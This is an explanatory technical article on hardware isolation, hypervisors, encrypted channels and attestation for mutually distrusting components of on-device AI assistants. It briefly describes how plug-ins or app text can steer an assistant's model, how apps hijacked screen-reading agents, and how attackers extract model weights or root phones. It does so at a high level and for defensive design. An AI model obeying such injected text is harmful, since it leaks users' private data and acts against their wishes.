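# Secure communication and attestation between mutually distrusting components in on-device AI systems

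## The parts of an on-device AI system and why they distrust one another

An on-device AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks using a language model that runs on the user's phone or laptop instead of a company's servers. Running the model locally keeps personal data on the device, shortens the wait for an answer and lets the assistant work offline. It also puts software from several companies on the same machine as the user's messages, appointments and payment details. Each company has its own secrets, and none can assume that the others will behave well. Designers therefore have to limit what each piece of software can read and change, and give it a way to check what is at the other end of a connection before it sends anything private.

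Each separately supplied piece of the system is a component. In security engineering, one component distrusts another when its supplier has built it to stay safe even if the other misbehaves. The supplier need not suspect anyone of bad intent. For example, a calendar developer may think well of a phone maker and still want appointments to stay private if somebody breaks into the phone.

### Who supplies what

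The host is the device's main operating system, here usually Android. Google publishes Android, and manufacturers such as Samsung and Xiaomi add their own code before selling a phone. The host runs ordinary apps, draws the screen and controls the network connection.

The assistant itself has several parts. An inference service loads the model and computes its output. The company that trained the model supplies the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The agent is the program around the model. It keeps track of the conversation, adds the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see) and carries out the actions proposed in the model's output. A database holds an index of the user's emails, messages and appointments. Plug-ins are third-party code that the assistant can call, and they may hold their own data about the user.

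This division follows current designs. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) lists databases, inference and agents as the components of AISeal, Google's protected environment for assistants. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that isolates each component in its own compartment. It distinguishes between model providers, agent providers, application providers, users, and users' devices.

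Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes Android's official plug-in mechanism. An app's developer declares functions, such as creating a calendar event or adding items to a shopping list, and Android keeps a register of them. An assistant such as Google's Gemini searches the register, picks a function and calls it with details from the user's request. Android grants permission to call another app's functions only to authorized system assistants.

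### A calendar and a shop

Suppose a user has two plug-ins from different companies. The calendar plug-in holds her appointments, including a hospital visit on Thursday and her mother's birthday party on Saturday. The shopping plug-in holds her past orders, her address and a saved payment card. She asks the assistant to order her mother a present that will arrive before the party.

The host passes her sentence to the agent. The agent combines it with the system prompt and a description of the available functions, and sends the text to the inference service. The model's output names a calendar search. The agent runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the inference service again. This time the output names a function of the shopping plug-in and includes a delivery date. The user confirms, and the agent places the order. The shop needed only a date from the calendar. It didn't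 need to know about the hospital visit, although the calendar's reply may have put both appointments into the same text.

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rule that Android's designers follow for ordinary apps. An action goes ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree to it. Whoever creates a piece of data controls it by default, so an app controls the files in its private directory and the user controls files in shared storage. This control is technical and does not determine legal ownership. The table below extends the rule to the example. Anyone not listed in a cell should have no access.

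| Data | May read | May alter |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | User; calendar plug-in; agent and inference service, for the entries a request needs | User; calendar plug-in |
| Past orders and address | User; shopping plug-in; agent and inference service, for the details a request needs | User; shopping plug-in |
| Saved payment card | User; shopping plug-in | User; shopping plug-in |
| Delivery date sent to the shop | User; agent; inference service; shopping plug-in | User; agent |
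| Index of personal data | User; database; agent, for the entries a request needs | User; database |
| The request and the final answer | User; host; agent; inference service | User for the request; agent for the answer |
| System prompt | Agent's supplier; agent; inference service | Agent's supplier |
| Model weights | Model's supplier; inference service | Model's supplier |

The host appears in only one row of the table, and it is there because the user types and reads through its keyboard and screen. An ordinary phone falls well short of what the table describes, because the host's core can reach the memory of every ordinary app.

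### What each party fears

An app's developer fears the host, which can read the app's data while the app is using it and can feed the app false information. Plug-ins also depend on the host to verify that a caller is legitimate. According to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*, Android used to pass each function the name and signing details of the calling app. Starting with the version code-named Cinnamon Bun, the name is always an empty string and the signing details are unknown. The calendar plug-in therefore has to rely on the host to have checked the caller's permission. If an attacker controls the host, the plug-in cannot use this interface to tell Gemini from an impostor. The host's makers also have reason to worry about apps, because Android lets users install code from any source, without central vetting.

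The model's owner distrusts the device's owner because training a model is expensive and the finished weights sit in a file on a stranger's phone. Android's rules give that file little secrecy. Mayrhofer and colleagues treat the code and data shipped inside an app as public, with only their integrity to protect. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences in mobile on-device AI, describes how attackers exploit this. Some tools unpack an app and search for the file endings that common AI frameworks use. If the developer has encrypted the model, other tools wait until the app decrypts it and copy it from memory. Defences that rely on software alone leave much exposed. DynaMO, a tool in the survey that disguises the model's structure and weights, cut weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% and raised memory use by 28.1%.

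Agent providers have a similar worry about their prompts and decision logic. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that a leaked system prompt exposes a trade secret and also makes it easier for an attacker to write text that subverts the instructions. Providers also want to protect the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the inference service doesn't have to process the same text twice. Someone who can read the cache may be able to reconstruct the prompt, and someone who can change it may be able to steer the model without altering any visible text.

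A plug-in's developer distrusts rival plug-ins. Purchase histories and a place in the assistant's recommendations are both worth money to a competing shop. A rival plug-in might try to read the data directly, or return text designed to make the model favour its own products. Attackers also sometimes slip malicious code into an update to an honest plug-in. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, lists compromised plug-in updates and malicious tools among the main concerns for assistants.

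The user has reason to distrust all of them, since any component that handles her data can leak it or act against her wishes. Designers disagree about how far she can trust her own phone. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their devices, but that providers trust neither the host nor one another. Ang and Jiang designed AISeal to keep personal data safe even if the host is fully compromised. Assuming that the host may be compromised suits the calendar example better, because a hospital appointment is the user's secret rather than any provider's.

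### What there is to protect

Confidentiality means that only permitted parties can read something, so the shop reading about the hospital visit would violate it. Integrity means that only permitted parties can change something, and it would fail if a rival changed the delivery address. Availability means that a system works when someone needs it. A plug-in could undermine this by flooding the assistant with calls until it stopped responding. The isolation techniques in use on phones mostly aim to protect confidentiality and integrity. In AgenTEE, the untrusted part of the system still allocates processor time and memory, so it can deprive a component of both even though it cannot read that component's data.

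Huang and colleagues divide the security of mobile on-device AI into three areas:

- *User-governed input integrity* concerns the path from the keyboard, camera or app to the model. The data that the model processes should be the data that the user meant to supply.
- *Device-resident model security* concerns the stored model, which its owner wants nobody to copy or tamper with.
- *Device-native environment confinement* concerns the model while it runs, when decrypted weights and intermediate results lie in memory alongside other software.

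The survey also ranks attackers by how practical their attacks are. It rates attacks on the stored model as more practical, because anyone can install the app on their own phone and take as long as they need. Huang and colleagues consider control over the model's inputs a much stronger assumption, since the user normally decides what goes in. That judgement suits apps that classify photographs, which are the focus of most of the research they cover, but not the calendar and the shop, where plug-ins write part of the model's input and a product description can contain an instruction. The survey lists poisoned app data and compromised tool outputs among the risks of assistants that act for the user, but leaves them for future work.

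### Four attackers

A malicious plug-in faces the fewest obstacles of any attacker, because the user installed it and the assistant calls it. It can return misleading text and collect whatever the agent sends. Ordinary apps can also do damage. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) reports seven attack techniques against five mainstream frameworks for agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. Apps with no special control over the phone redirected the agents' actions and stole credentials, and every framework tested was vulnerable. An assistant that calls functions does not depend on the screen in this way, but it still reads text that other parties wrote.

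An attacker who has compromised the host is far more powerful, and has usually gained root (the account with unrestricted powers over an operating system) or control of the kernel (the system's core). To make this harder, Android runs each third-party app under its own user identity. A system-wide policy restricts which files and devices the app can reach, and a filter blocks some of its requests to the kernel.

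Recent research shows that apps can get past these barriers on current phones. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes how an ordinary app gained root on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and the related brands Oppo, OnePlus and Realme. The same strategy worked on all of them by exploiting flaws in code that the manufacturers had added to Android. Calif, the security company where Maar works, says the attacks ran on five models, including the Galaxy S26 Ultra and the Xiaomi 17. All five had the manufacturer's July 2026 software and a locked bootloader, the start-up program that refuses modified systems. In September 2026, *OnePlus Flaws Let Malicious Apps Gain Root Access* (Jungco, 2026) reported two more flaws, unpatched at the time, that let an installed app gain root without asking for special permissions.

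Project Zero (2026), Google's security research team, combined two flaws to gain root access to the company's own Pixel 10 without any action by the victim. The team found one of the flaws after examining a single driver for two hours, and wrote an exploit for it in less than a day. Google has since patched both. This research doesn't show how many real victims there have been, but it does show that a skilled attacker can plausibly take over an up-to-date phone, so designers must plan for host compromise.

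Someone holding the device may be a thief, a border official, a partner who knows the passcode, or the owner. The owner matters most to the model's supplier. *This new app lets you root your Galaxy flagship without tripping Knox* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a free tool that gives owners of some older Galaxy flagships temporary root access. The tool leaves the bootloader locked, and Play Integrity, the Google service through which apps check that a phone is genuine and unmodified, keeps working. Root access ends at the next restart, and newer security patches block the tool. Others holding the device may attack the chip itself with laboratory equipment, a threat that Abdollahi and colleagues leave out of scope.

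A network attacker controls the connection between the phone and the outside world, for instance through a fake Wi-Fi access point. Security analysis usually assumes that this attacker can read, change, delay, drop and replay every message. This assumption is also useful inside the phone when two protected components exchange messages through a compromised host, because the host has the same control over those messages.

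### Cryptographic tools

Messages that pass through untrusted parts of the system need their own protection. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, and changing one character of the calendar plug-in's code produces a completely different hash. A component's measurement is the hash of its code or configuration, taken before the component runs.

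A hash alone does not protect a message from tampering, because an attacker who alters the message can compute a new hash. A message authentication code solves this with a secret key *k* that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. Without *k*, an attacker cannot produce a matching tag. But either holder of the key could have made the tag, so it cannot prove to an outsider which of them did.

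Digital signatures remove that limit. The signer makes signatures with a private key, and anybody can check them with the matching public key. The checker still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain holder. The key that signed it may have its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the checker already trusts, such as a chip maker's. This certificate chain is valid only if every signature in it is valid. Attestation, signed evidence of what code a component was running when it was measured, relies on such chains.

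Diffie–Hellman key agreement lets two components create a shared secret over a line that others can hear. They agree publicly on a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The agent picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*<sup>*a*</sup> by *p*. The calendar plug-in picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, the agent sends 4, the plug-in sends 10, and both compute 18. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or equivalent calculations on elliptic curves, so that a listener cannot recover *a* or *b*.

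With this method alone, a compromised host that carries the messages can run one exchange with the agent and another with the plug-in, then read everything that passes between them. To prevent this, the agent and the plug-in have to authenticate the exchange, for example by signing the values they send. The host might also record a signed approval of an order and deliver it again the next day, when the signature is still valid. To guard against such replays, the receiver sends a fresh nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a signed reply that contains it.

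### Isolation and the trusted computing base

Encryption protects data in transit between components, but the inference service has to decrypt a request before the model can process it. Both the text and the key are then in memory, where a compromised host could read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory and execution are protected from the rest of the system, including the main operating system. This protection slows the model. Huang and colleagues cite TZ-LLM, which runs a language model inside a TEE on a phone-type processor. It lengthened the wait for the first piece of an answer by 5.2 to 28.3% and slowed the rest by 1.3 to 4.9%.

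Virtual machines can also separate components. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and share of memory. A small privileged program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines and controls which memory each may use. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, can create protected virtual machines (pVMs), whose memory the host cannot read or change.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if a flaw in it would break the claim, whether or not it deserves confidence. For a calendar running as an ordinary Android app, the TCB includes the whole kernel, with its millions of lines of code and the manufacturers' additions in which Maar found flaws. If the calendar runs inside a pVM, the TCB no longer includes that kernel, but it still includes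 the hypervisor, the chip, the firmware and the software within the virtual machine.

Whether a component belongs in the TCB also depends on the security claim. In AgenTEE, the TCB can exclude the host for the secrecy of the model weights, because they never enter the host's memory unencrypted. It still includes the host for the user's request, which reaches the agent through an app running there.

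## How the processor and hypervisor keep components apart

Moving the calendar plug-in into a protected virtual machine removes the Android kernel from the plug-in's trusted computing base only if something more privileged than the kernel controls memory. Arm processors, which run nearly all phones, have four privilege levels. Apps run at EL0, the lowest, operating-system kernels at EL1, hypervisors at EL2, and the phone maker's firmware at EL3. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, is therefore more privileged than both the Android kernel and the kernels inside the protected machines.

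### How pKVM controls memory

KVM Forum's *pKVM deep dive* (2022) describes how the host's kernel loses some of its privileges as the phone boots. The bootloader verifies the kernel and starts it at EL2. The kernel leaves a small piece of code there, drops to EL1 and reserves some memory for the hypervisor. It then calls pKVM, which builds a table of the memory the host may access and removes its own memory from that table. The host can then communicate with pKVM only through hypercalls, which are requests in a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the kernel later would still need a flaw in pKVM to undo these steps.

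The table adds a second stage to address translation. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The processor looks up each address in a page table to find the physical page, usually a 4 KB block, that holds the data. With a hypervisor in place there are two lookups:

virtual address → stage 1 table → intermediate address → stage 2 table → physical address

Each kernel writes its own stage 1 tables, but only pKVM can write the stage 2 tables. Suppose the hospital appointment is stored in physical page 7000. The calendar's stage 2 table maps that page, but the host's does not. A compromised host kernel can write anything into its stage 1 tables, but the stage 2 lookup for page 7000 still fails and the processor blocks the access.

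To fill in these tables, pKVM tracks who owns each page. Perret (2020), in *mem_protect.h*, defines three states. A machine may own a page exclusively, own it while sharing it with another machine, or borrow it from another owner. The host gives up pages one at a time as a protected machine needs them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Protected KVM (pKVM)* page describes the transfer:

1. The calendar touches a page that it doesn't have yet, and the processor passes control to the host.
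2. The host picks a free page and pins it so that nothing else can move or reuse it.
3. pKVM removes the page from the host's stage 2 table and adds it to the calendar's.
4. The calendar carries on from where it stopped.

If a program on the host later tries to read that page, Linux stops it with a memory error. Some system calls can force the page back to the host, but pKVM fills it with zeros first. A hostile host can therefore destroy the calendar's working data but not read it.

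pKVM also saves and restores the processor's registers when it switches between the host and a protected machine, which keeps the host from seeing the values that the calendar was working on. There is a small exception. pKVM cannot tell memory from a device until it has mapped the page, so the first access to each page goes through the host. If the calendar is writing to the page, the host sees the value. Software in the protected machine could avoid leaking a secret by writing a zero to each new page first.

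The calendar still has to share some memory with the host to receive requests and send answers, so it makes a hypercall that names a region to share. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KVM/arm64-specific hypercalls exposed to guests*, this gives the host permission to read, write and execute the region. Anything private that passes through the region must be encrypted, and the two ends must first set up an authenticated channel to do this.

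Stage 2 tables constrain the main processor, but other parts of a phone can read memory too. A camera or graphics processor copies data to and from memory directly, which is called direct memory access (DMA). If the host could make the graphics processor copy page 7000 into one of the host's own pages, the host could read the calendar's data despite the stage 2 tables. The chip therefore needs a separate unit that checks each device's memory accesses. The Android Open Source Project's *Security* page says that chip makers must meet extra requirements to support pKVM, and that pKVM cannot provide confidentiality without them. These requirements also cover software that runs at a higher privilege level than pKVM, such as the firmware.

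When the calendar's machine shuts down, pKVM wipes its memory pages before returning them to the host. An attacker might try to bypass this wipe by restarting the phone suddenly and searching memory for old data. To prevent this, Android's design requires the phone to wipe the memory of all protected machines before the operating system's bootloader runs again.

Most developers cannot create a protected machine directly, because only apps signed with the platform key, which the phone's maker holds, can request permission to do so. The calendar's developer would need the maker's help to run the plug-in in one.

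### Code size, certification and availability

One reason to trust pKVM is its small size. The Android Open Source Project says the part that runs at EL2 has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the whole Linux kernel. A smaller program gives attackers fewer places to find a flaw and is easier to verify mathematically. Google supports academic work on a proof. The count excludes the rest of the calendar's trusted computing base, including the operating system inside the protected machine, which is usually Microdroid, a cut-down version of Android.

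Outside evaluators have also tested pKVM under the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP), which has five assurance levels. *SESIP certificates*, the public register of the certification body TrustCB, shows that "pKVM Hypervisor Version 14-6.1" reached Level 5, the highest, on 30 July 2025. It is the only product listed at that level. Level 5 includes the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. According to Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level*, this means pKVM can resist skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge.

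DEKRA, which did the testing, states in *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) that the evaluation covered only software, so the certificate gives no assurance about a particular phone's chip or its control over DMA. The certificate also applies to only one named version of pKVM. It is still better evidence than most competing designs can offer. Google points out that many trusted execution environments have no formal certification or only a lower one, and says it will require manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for various security operations.

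Android's pKVM offers different protection from the version in mainline Linux, the code base from which Android's kernels derive. The Linux kernel documentation still describes pKVM as experimental. It lists DMA isolation as unimplemented, along with the firmware that checks a protected machine's software at start-up. Until a Linux kernel update on 23 October 2026, the host could access the processor state of protected machines. A company that built a laptop assistant on mainline Linux would get less protection than Android's documentation describes.

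pKVM does not protect availability. The host decides when each protected machine runs, allocates its memory, forwards its interrupts and supplies virtual devices such as a network card. A malicious host can simply never run the calendar. pKVM's designers accepted this weakness because the alternative was to put a large, complicated scheduler inside the hypervisor. In the other direction the protection does hold, since the host can always stop a protected machine and take back its memory. An agent that gets no reply from the calendar should therefore not conclude that the user has no appointments.

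### The case against relying on one hypervisor

Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) argue in *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* that pKVM has too much responsibility and too much power. They describe it as a single point of failure because its page tables are the only barrier between the host and the protected machines. If a bug left page 7000 in the host's table after pKVM had given that page to the calendar, nothing else would stop the host from reading the hospital appointment.

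pKVM can also reach the memory of the host and of every protected machine, which is more than it needs. A malicious plug-in that broke out of its own machine and took over pKVM would gain access to everything that ordinary Android holds. Because of weaknesses like these, Kuhne and colleagues do not count Android's framework as a trusted execution environment at all.

Kuhne and colleagues' remaining criticism concerns physical attacks, such as reading data from the wires between the processor and its memory. Recent Arm designs can encrypt memory, but a phone maker might leave encryption off for Android because it slows every access, drains the battery and may not work with every device. They add that turning it on would help little because the host and all the protected machines would share one key. That is true for attacks by a compromised host, but even a shared key would help against a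 thief probing the memory.

### Arm's four worlds

Kuhne and colleagues propose a system called Aster, which adds a barrier underneath the hypervisor. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a set of processor extensions that divides the machine into four worlds:

- The *normal world* runs Android, its apps and pKVM.
- The *secure world*, which Arm also calls TrustZone, runs a set of services that the manufacturer normally fixes in advance.
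- The *realm world* runs confidential virtual machines, known as realms, which the host can ask for at any time. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor keeps them apart.
- The *root world* contains the EL3 firmware that manages the rest.

The firmware assigns each granule of memory, for example a 4 KB page, to one world and records the assignment in the granule protection table. Only the firmware can change this table, and the hardware checks it on every memory access, in addition to the page tables. The worlds have different access rights, as the table below shows.

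| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With pKVM alone, the granule protection table cannot protect the calendar from the host, because both are in the normal world. If the calendar ran in the realm world, the table would block the host from accessing the calendar's memory even if pKVM's page tables contained a mistake.

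The root world is only for firmware, but Android and the protected machines can be arranged across the other three worlds in several ways. Kuhne and colleagues compared four of these arrangements against 18 requirements from Android's compatibility rules. For each requirement, they estimated how much engineering work each arrangement would need.

| Android in | Protected machines in | No change | Small change | Change to security architecture | Major rewrite |
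|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realm | Normal | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Realm | Secure | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Normal | Secure | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Normal | Realm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Aster leaves Android in the normal world and puts the protected virtual machines in the realm world. The realm world's monitor can already create and destroy virtual machines on request and give each one its own encryption key. Android's memory can stay unencrypted, so ordinary apps don't slow down. However, code in the realm world can read Android's memory. The only arrangement that keeps both sides apart by default puts Android in the realm world and the protected machines in the secure world. Aster instead adds a second granule protection table, which takes effect whenever realm code is running and hides all normal-world memory that Android hasn't agreed to share.

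Aster also changes whom the calendar's developer must trust. pKVM ships with Android, while the monitor and firmware come from Arm and the phone's manufacturer. Kuhne and colleagues think the monitor and firmware are easier to verify. The flaws Maar found in manufacturers' additions to Android may make a developer less sure, although those flaws were in the host, not the firmware.

### What Aster costs

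Kuhne and colleagues had no CCA hardware to test on, so they ran Android on QEMU, a program that emulates a processor. Android took about 20 minutes to boot this way. They measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small computer with an older Arm processor, using software that reproduces the realm world. The board couldn't run the version of Android they needed, so they rebuilt the relevant parts on ordinary Linux.

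On the board, Aster lengthened the system's start-up from 11.79 to 12.64 seconds. The time to start a protected machine rose from about 2.8 to 10.4 seconds, mainly because the firmware has to move the machine's memory from one world to the other. This delay would occur once in an assistant that keeps its plug-ins running, but an assistant that starts a new machine for each request would be very slow.

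Once running, the four test apps took 2.2% longer on average than under the existing Android design. An app that compiles code took 12.7% longer, while one that generates one-time passwords ran slightly faster. None of the apps ran an AI model, and each machine had a single processor core and 1 GB of memory.

The figures also leave out memory encryption. The hardware for separate keys was not yet available, so the prototype keeps track of the keys without encrypting anything. Aster's protection against physical attack is still a design, and its effect on a phone's speed is unknown.

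### The cost of splitting an app

Running a whole app inside a protected machine would add a lot of unnecessary code to the trusted computing base. Developers can instead move just the sensitive part there, but that part often needs data from the rest of the app. *AnBridge*, by Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, examined TensorFlow Lite, a library that many apps use to run AI models. It found that about 36% of the library's native functions, the compiled code that does the heavy computation, use data from the app's Java code.

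AnBridge leaves that data on the host and forwards each request for it across the boundary, because copying all of it into the protected machine would be slow and wasteful. Developers can then reuse most of their native code. Farina and colleagues tested the system on a Google Pixel 7 Pro running Android 14.

Their headline overhead of 2 to 14% applies when the protected code asks for a lot of data at once. Under that condition, network downloads took 2 to 5% longer and displaying an image took about 14% longer. The overhead was higher with many small requests. A request for up to 40 KB took about 0.2 milliseconds, of which fetching the data took no more than 0.01 milliseconds. A download that arrived in 8 KB pieces took 24 to 31% longer. File access slowed the most, from 742 MB per second outside the protected machine to 167 MB per second inside it.

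AnBridge did better with AI tasks. An image classifier took 2.6 milliseconds instead of 2.5, and a filter for social media comments took 410 instead of 407. Loading the filter's model for the first time was much slower, at 765 milliseconds instead of 207. Both models were small, at 146 KB for the classifier and 26 MB for the filter. Language models are often more than a hundred times larger than the filter's model, so it is hard to predict from these results how an assistant would perform.

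Farina and colleagues argue that the data left on the host doesn't need protection because it mostly consists of inputs and results. This makes sense if the secret is the model, but in the calendar example the result may be the hospital appointment, which the developer would have to keep inside the protected machine or encrypt before it left. Farina and colleagues also exclude attacks in which the host sends malformed data to exploit a bug in the protected code. AnBridge gives a compromised host many chances to attempt this, because the host answers every forwarded request.

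### Why GPUs and neural accelerators are difficult

Phones can run large models faster and with less power on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit specialised for AI calculations. Both share memory with the main processor. To run the assistant's model, the GPU has to read the weights and the user's request from memory that the host must not access. But the GPU's driver, the software that assigns its work and sets up its page tables, is normally part of the host. A compromised driver could direct the GPU to copy the user's request somewhere else.

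*PORTAL* (Sang, Lee and colleagues) explains how Arm chips control such devices. A system memory management unit (SMMU) gives each device an identifier and looks up which memory that device may use. Whoever controls the SMMU's tables controls what the GPU can reach, so control of the tables has to move from the host to the hypervisor or to software in another world. Control of the registers that start and stop the GPU's work has to move in the same way.

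A hypervisor can then assign the GPU to one protected machine, but nothing else can use the GPU while it is assigned. This works badly on a phone, which needs its GPU to draw the screen. Sang and colleagues criticise earlier CCA designs for tying a device to the same virtual machine for as long as that machine exists. Farina and colleagues instead have the host lend a device to a protected machine, but they leave GPUs for future work.

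Other designs put encrypted data in memory that any component can reach, but only the protected machine and the device can decrypt it. Sang and colleagues report that existing designs of this kind add more than 40% to running time, and some devices cannot do the cryptography. Their own system, PORTAL, leaves the data unencrypted and uses the granule protection table and the SMMU to reserve a region of memory for one realm and one device. PORTAL added a one-time overhead of 9.8% and ran selected programs 1.07 to 9.07 times as fast as designs with encryption. Like Aster, it has not run on a real CCA chip. Sang and colleagues used an emulator and an ordinary Arm board with a GPU.

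PORTAL assumes that nobody can tap a phone's memory, because it sits in the same package as the processor. Kuhne and colleagues assume that an attacker can. Which assumption is better depends on whose data is at stake. A thief probably won't dismantle a chip to read somebody's calendar, but a company might well dismantle chips in its own phones to copy a valuable model.

Lending out an accelerator can also expose leftover data. pKVM wipes pages of main memory before it returns them, but a GPU also has small internal memories that the page tables don't cover. If the driver doesn't clear these between tasks, the next program may be able to read what the last one left behind. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, LeftoverLocals, in GPUs from several makers, including Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. On an AMD card, its researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct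 another program's conversation with a language model. Trusted software therefore has to erase the GPU's internal memory, as well as change its permissions, before the GPU passes from the assistant to a game.

### Designs from Apple, Microsoft and Samsung

Apple's exclaves are parts of its operating systems that run separately from the main kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel does not automatically control them. Apple uses them for its own sensitive functions, such as the indicator that shows when a camera is on, and does not open them to other companies' plug-ins. Apple has published much less about how exclaves work than Google has about pKVM, so their design is harder for outsiders to check.

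Windows lets outside developers protect part of an app with a virtualization-based security enclave, a signed code library that the app loads into its own process. Microsoft's hypervisor prevents the rest of the app and the ordinary Windows kernel from reading the enclave's memory. An enclave has no full operating system and can call only a limited set of Windows functions, so it suits a small job such as guarding an encryption key better than running a whole assistant.

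Samsung's Islet project uses Arm's realm world, as Aster does, but focuses on making it easy for app developers to use. Islet's *Extending Confidential Computing for Android* describes how a developer marks one of an app's services as confidential. Islet then generates the code that runs the service in a realm and forwards calls to it. Other apps can keep using the service without changes. Unlike AnBridge, Islet can run Java code on the protected side. The project has demonstrated a question-answering model in a realm, though only on virtual Android devices.

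*From Pixels To Agents* (Ozkan and Jeong, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much Islet slows a system down. In its tests, running a model in a realm took up to 10% longer, and loading it took up to 90% longer. Messages took up to ten times as long to process. Reserving space for the model when the system starts removed 80% of the loading overhead, but this works only for a single model of known size. The tests ran on QEMU, so results on a real phone could be quite different.

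Ozkan and Jeong also consider whether an assistant's model and its stored memories of the user should share a realm. Sharing is faster, but text that subverts the model can then put the memories at risk too. Using two realms keeps them apart, but every exchange between them then requires a message, which takes extra time.

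## How a component's code is measured and certified

Isolation keeps the host out of the calendar plug-in's memory, but it doesn't show anyone else what code is running there. Suppose the calendar company's server stores a copy of the user's appointments. It should send them only to the company's own plug-in, running in a protected virtual machine on a genuine phone. But the server receives only network traffic, which a compromised host could produce itself. Attestation gives the server signed evidence to check before it sends anything.

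### Evidence and results

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the standard vocabulary. The document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It has three main roles:

- The *attester* produces evidence about itself. In the example, this is the calendar's virtual machine.
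- The *verifier* checks the evidence and produces an attestation result.
- The *relying party* acts on the result. Here it is the calendar company's server, which either sends the appointments or refuses.

Evidence is a set of claims, normally signed by the device, such as the hashes of the operating system and the plug-in. To judge whether those hashes are good, the verifier compares them with reference values, which are known measurements of genuine software. It usually also needs an endorsement, such as a certificate in which a manufacturer vouches for the key inside the chip. The verifier then signs an attestation result, for example that the phone started securely and is running version 13 of the calendar.

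With a verifier in place, the server has to trust only the verifier's key, not every chip maker's. The server still makes the final decision, so if the company has found a serious bug in version 13, its server can reject the plug-in even though the result is genuine.

The messages can take two routes. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier.

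On either route, an attacker might present old evidence from before the phone's software changed. Many trusted execution environments cannot reliably timestamp evidence, because they have no clock of their own and cannot rely on the host's. The party checking the evidence can instead send a nonce to be signed with it, which shows that the signature is fresh. The signed measurements may still be older, because the phone usually takes them at start-up.

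### Deriving keys from code

Each stage of the boot process measures the next stage before starting it, because a malicious component that reported its own hash could give the hash of an honest one instead. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes a standard way to do this, called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). The group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) went out for public comment in July as a draft of version 1.3.

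Android follows Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in details that the standard leaves to implementers. The process starts with the unique device secret, a random number of at least 256 bits that differs in every chip. Only code that nobody can change after manufacture may read it. This code, stored in the chip's read-only memory (ROM), collects five inputs about the next stage:

- *Code* is a hash of the program itself.
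- *Configuration* covers security settings that may change from one boot to the next, such as whether a debugging port is on.
- *Authority* is a hash that represents whoever may sign the program, usually based on their public key.
- *Mode* is normal, debug, recovery or not configured.
- *Hidden* is an optional value that affects the keys but appears in no certificate. A manufacturer can use it for a secret that changes at every factory reset.

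The ROM mixes these inputs with the device secret to make two new secrets for the next stage. The standard calls such a secret a compound device identifier, or CDI. One is for attestation and the other is for sealing, which means encrypting stored data so that only the same component can read it later. If *A*<sub>*n*</sub> and *S*<sub>*n*</sub> are the attestation and sealing secrets of stage *n*, then:

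*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = KDF(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = KDF(*S*<sub>*n*</sub>, H(authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins values end to end. KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can recover the original secret from the output. At the first step, the device secret serves as both *A* and *S*. The full formulas also include a different label for each kind of secret, so the two results are never the same.

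The ROM now has to certify what it measured. It does so as follows:

1. It derives a key pair from the device secret, then locks that secret until the next boot.
2. It derives a second key pair from the next stage's attestation secret.
3. It signs a certificate with the first private key. The certificate contains the next stage's public key and all the inputs except the hidden one.
4. It destroys the first private key and starts the next stage, handing over the certificate and the two new secrets.

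The next stage repeats the process for the stage after it, using its own secrets in place of the chip's. Each stage must destroy or lock its secrets before it hands over control. A program that keeps running, such as a hypervisor, must prevent everything it starts from accessing its secrets.

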